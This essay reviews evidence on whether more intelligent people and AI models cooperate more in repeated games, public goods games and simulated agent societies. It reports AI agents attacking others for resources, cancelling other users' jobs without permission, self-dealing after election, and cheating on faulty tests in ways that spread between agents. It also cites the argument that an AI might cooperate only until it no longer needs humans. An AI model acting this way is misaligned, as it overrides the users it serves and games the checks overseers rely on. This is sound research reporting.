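Here *a* and *b* are the strength of the owner's and the rival's evidence, and ψ measures how much the court favours the truth. With ψ = 0.8 and *m* = 1, an owner whose evidence is as strong as the rival's wins 80 per cent of the time. If the rival's evidence is four times as strong, this falls to 50 per cent, and if it is 20 times as strong, to 17 per cent. Enforceable property protects a weaker agent from a much more persuasive one only if courts can still recognise the truth.

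## Whether smarter players cooperate more

The players in Kimbrough's experiments were about equally able, so the results can't show whether more intelligent players are better at replacing theft with trade. Other researchers have compared people with different test scores and AI systems with different capabilities. Most of these studies use the prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits everyone. A player defects by keeping its money or taking advantage of a cooperative partner.

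### People grouped by test score

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later, the students played repeated games, with the higher scorers in some sessions and the lower scorers in others. The researchers did not tell the students how they had formed the groups.

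In the prisoner's dilemma, partners who both cooperated earned 48 points each, and partners who both defected earned 25. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play again. When a game ended, everyone changed partners and started a new one.

High and low scorers cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. The high scorers' rate then climbed to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40 per cent.

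Kindness alone does not explain why the high scorers cooperated more. When Proto and colleagues asked players whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, high and low scorers gave similar answers. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, both groups mostly defected, except in one session of high scorers.

Cooperation could still have been an equilibrium in that version, since these payoffs require only an 8 per cent chance of another round (δ = 0.08). But a player who cooperates gets only 12 in that round if the partner defects. Suppose each player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, cooperating is better if the partner is more than 16 per cent likely to do the same. With a 50 per cent chance, that threshold rises to 38 per cent.

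The researchers also tried three other games. A gap in cooperation appeared only where a player could gain immediately by breaking a successful arrangement.

| Game | Successful arrangement | Immediate result of breaking it | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Both cooperate and get 48 | 50 instead of 48 | Large |
| **Battle of the sexes with a compromise** | Both compromise and get 48 | 52 instead of 48 | Large |
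| **Stag hunt** | Both hunt the stag and get 48 | 25 instead of 48 | None |
| **Battle of the sexes** | Partners take turns at getting 48 and 25 | Nothing for either player | Little, though high scorers learned to take turns faster |

Proto and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to mistakes. Low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect after both partners had cooperated in a round, even though defecting lowered their expected total earnings. Psychologists call this kind of mistake "goal neglect", which means knowing a rule but failing to apply it. High scorers were at least as quick as low scorers to punish a partner who defected.

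Small differences in error rates can add up over several rounds. If each partner defects by mistake 1 per cent of the time, cooperation lasts four rounds in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent if each does so 5 per cent of the time. Low scorers also chose worse strategies. Towards the end of their sessions, 44 per cent of their play fitted a strategy of always defecting, although conditional cooperation would have earned them 28 per cent more.

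In sessions grouped by agreeableness, the more agreeable players cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the gap shrank as players gained experience. Intelligence, by contrast, helped players sustain profitable cooperation.

High scorers did not exploit the others when the groups were mixed. Cooperation in mixed sessions was about 14 per cent higher than in sessions of low scorers alone, and not significantly different from that in sessions of high scorers. These players did not know each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that disclosing scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners with lower scores. In a battle of the sexes game with fairly equal payoffs, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome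 they preferred. Knowing about a gap in ability can therefore undermine cooperation that would otherwise have survived.

### Evidence from many universities

An earlier and broader study, *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008), compared universities by combining repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. Jones thinks people with higher scores are more patient and better at working out what game they are playing.

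The data cannot confirm that explanation. A university's average score is a rough guide to the scores of the few students who took part, and selective universities differ from others in wealth, social life and how much students expect to trust each other. Proto and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing students at one university. They could not assign intelligence at random, but they found no other systematic differences between their high and low scorers that could explain the gap.

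Smaller studies point the same way, with varying strength. In 1974, Terhune found a correlation of only 0.1 between a pair's test scores and its mutual cooperation, which was not statistically significant. In 1999, Segal and Hershberger found a correlation of 0.31, but they studied twins, who already had good reason to trust each other. Burks and colleagues found that more intelligent people sent more money to a partner in a trust game, where a selfish player who expected a selfish partner would send nothing. The game was played only once, so the prospect of future rounds cannot explain this cooperation.

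### From learning agents to reasoning models

In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of AI agents in two simple video games. In one, the agents gathered apples and could temporarily remove each other with a beam. In the other, they played wolves who earned more by catching prey together. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in the first game and cooperated more in the second. Aiming the beam and coordinating a hunt both took skill, so a larger network made the more difficult behaviour in each game easier to learn.

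Later studies used language models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without this ability from four developers. Each model played each game 100 times. In the public goods game, each point a player contributed was doubled and split equally among four players, so the contributor got back only half a point.

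| Models | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the public goods game, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1** | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| **Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| **DeepSeek's V3 and R1** | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| **Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The models in a pair may differ in more than reasoning, but reasoning also reduced cooperation when the model stayed the same. Asking GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps cut its cooperation in the public goods game from 96 to 33 per cent.

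Defecting earns a player more in a game played once, so these models may simply have found the choice that earned them the most. Li and Shirado also ran ten-round public goods games, in which groups of four o1 models averaged 740 points, less than a fifth of the 3,932 that groups of GPT-4o earned. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. Groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

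A patient player should do better by cooperating than by free-riding if free-riding ends all future contributions. With the doubled pool, each of four players gets 2 per round if all contribute 1, while a lone free-rider gets 2.5 once and then 1 in each later round. Players with a δ of at least one third could therefore sustain cooperation. But Li and Shirado told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", so it is unclear whether o1 failed to see the value of long-term cooperation or had no reason to expect a long game.

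In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, each copy chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other, and then how many of 20 tokens to contribute. A member could spend one token to take three from another member.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Players contributing 5 or less |
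|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 30% |

The o1 models contributed less than the models without built-in reasoning, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned longer. But its earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. At the highest reasoning setting, players punished nearly as often as they rewarded, which probably explains part of the loss. The title's claim that reasoning corrupts therefore fits the gap between older model families better than it fits the effect of more reasoning within one model.

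### What newer models do when told to win

These studies leave the models' goals largely unstated, so a cooperative answer may reflect a model's guess about what the user wants. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed some of this ambiguity by telling six models to maximise their own points. When they played a dilemma only once, the recent models almost always defected, with or without reasoning, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The gap between reasoning and other models largely disappeared once they all had the same selfish instruction.

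Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the table, zero means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens if users keep switching to whichever models earn the most.

| Arrangement | Gains from cooperation achieved | After users switch to better-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| **Game played once** | 7% | 2% |
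| **Repeated game with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **New partners who can see a player's record** | 32% | Not measured |
| **A mediator that can play on behalf of those who agree** | 70% | 100% |
| **Binding contracts to pay each other** | 80% | 100% |

Competition drove out cooperation when the game was played once, but established it almost completely when players could protect themselves. GPT-4o, the most generous model in the unprotected game, earned the least under contracts and mediation. In some cases it worked out that accepting the mediator was its best choice, but it still chose at random to stay unpredictable. More capable models generally gained more from enforceable agreements, which supports the case for contract rights if an AI knows that others will enforce them.

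A selfish player who looks ahead has a reason to cooperate only while its partner can still respond to a defection. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had models play ten-round games and told them when each game would end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a far-sighted selfish player would if it expected its partner to reward cooperation until then. Claude Opus 4.6 also rarely forgave a defection, but it still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Foresight cannot explain this last-round cooperation, because the partner could no longer retaliate.

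Across 25 models, overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores in games of coordination and strategic reasoning varied much less. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone cannot explain the opposite trends.

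The frontier models played only against fixed strategies and went through each combination only once, whereas the smaller models also played each other. Different opponents may therefore explain some of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, but probably little of it. Even after its opponent had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

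### When a longer memory hurts

A player needs some memory to reward cooperation and punish defection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven mostly small open models in four games of up to 500 rounds. They told the models to aim for the highest long-term total and gave each round a 99 per cent chance of being followed by another. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

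A longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed above about 95 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 21 per cent when it could see 80. One defection leads to retaliation, and a model with a long record continues to see both. When Liu and colleagues replaced the record with an equally long invented history of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered.

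They also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. This supports the idea that memory reduces cooperation when models focus on the past instead of planning ahead. The evidence is not conclusive, because 98 per cent of the training examples also ended with the player choosing to cooperate. The model may have learned a general tendency to cooperate, even though the other games used different names for the choices.

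In Proto and colleagues' experiments, intelligent people were good at remembering what a partner had done and had the discipline to keep a profitable arrangement going. An AI system can have the memory without the discipline. A single measure of capability therefore predicts cooperation poorly, even in repeated games where defection has consequences.

### Agents that can work, trade or steal

Simulated societies give AI agents more choices than a two-option game. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents with no explicit goal gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In a harsher test, they put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each, no way to find more, and no rule discouraging an attack.

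GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of them. The five other models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not attack, while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent, a bigger change than switching between many of the models made.

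Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put nine agents in a world where they could farm, trade or rob each other. The agents started with little food and often robbed their neighbours. Over time, they submitted to one ruler in return for protection and began to trade peacefully. Dai and colleagues compare this with Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a violent state of nature by giving up rights to a sovereign. But they had instructed the agents to want peace and stability as well as survival and status, so some of the peace came from those instructions.

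Agents can also take advantage of others without robbing them. In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), six agents lived on energy that they could earn only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. They could give energy away but not steal it. In one world without paid work, nobody transferred anything. In 12 worlds where work gave agents something to exchange, they made 86 transfers, including loans and gifts that kept others alive, although two of these worlds had none. When agents elected one of themselves to hand out the scarce jobs, the winner gave itself more of them, and energy became less equally distributed. Some agents promised jobs in return for votes.

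Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a more realistic kind of conflict. In one test, each agent ran jobs for a different researcher, and all the agents shared a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent.

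Some agents cancelled or shrank another user's jobs without permission. Teams of GPT-5.6 or Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial on average, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5 and never for Claude Opus 5. These actions usually accompanied a better result for the group, so the agents may have been clearing away less valuable work rather than simply helping themselves, but they still overrode what another user wanted. Independent judges would make the comparison between companies more convincing, because Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the agents had permission and the project had ties to Anthropic.

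Clearer instructions about what to prioritise made a large difference, even though the models were no more intelligent. In a test where agents booked urgent appointments for different patients at a full clinic, Claude Opus 5 teams fully succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent. After Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit and finish the booking, the teams succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases.

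### Ability, training and goals

Other agents' example can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated when they saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of evidence in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

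In another experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat, 59 went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

Breaking a rule to pass a test is different from exploiting a trading partner, but the experiment separates ability from behaviour unusually clearly. Luna's abilities were the same whether it worked alone or in a team. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, so it had noticed the problem and still stayed honest. Vaid suggests that differences in training may explain part of the gap between models. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates'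 code far more often than GPT-5.5.

In people, motives and ability can also change separately. Ahlskog (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, models a person who divides a limited resource between themselves, the people close to them and everyone else, according to how much they care about each. For illustration, if the shares are proportional to how much the person cares, someone who cares in the ratio 6:3:1 keeps 60 hours out of 100, gives 30 to family and friends, and gives 10 to everyone else.

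If a treatment doubles this person's concern for family and friends, strangers get only 8 hours. If it halves self-interest instead, family and friends get 43 hours and strangers get 14. Ahlskog therefore recommends reducing self-interest, with cognitive enhancement as a complement. The proposal depends on people already caring about others to some degree, because neither reducing self-interest nor raising intelligence would create concern for others in someone who has none.

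### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

Some people expect advanced AI to be benevolent because more intelligent people tend to cooperate more. Hall and Waser, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares criticised, held a related view. In response to this reasoning, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman argued in *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010) that an AI might cooperate only while that was useful to it, and might stop once it was powerful enough to do without human help. They also argued that greater intelligence would not by itself give the AI kinder goals.

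The post *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* makes a similar objection to drawing conclusions about AI from Jones's study. The participants were all human, and an AI need not share human motives. They were also university students, a narrow sample even of humans.

*Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?* quotes a passage suggesting the opposite, that intelligence helps defectors more than cooperators because defection requires trickery and deception, and answers it with Jones's results. That answer works for repeated games, where a cheat soon loses its partner's cooperation, but less well for single encounters or for cheating that nobody can detect.

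Fox and Shulman's argument is more convincing for machines. Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human habits of cooperation, but the same companies have produced models that cooperate readily and models that hardly cooperate. The human experiments also gave partners equal power to punish each other, whatever their test scores. Intelligent students therefore had something to lose by defecting, and they were better at remembering it. An agent that nobody could punish would be like Gemini 3 Pro in round ten. If it were selfish, looking further ahead would give it no reason to cooperate.
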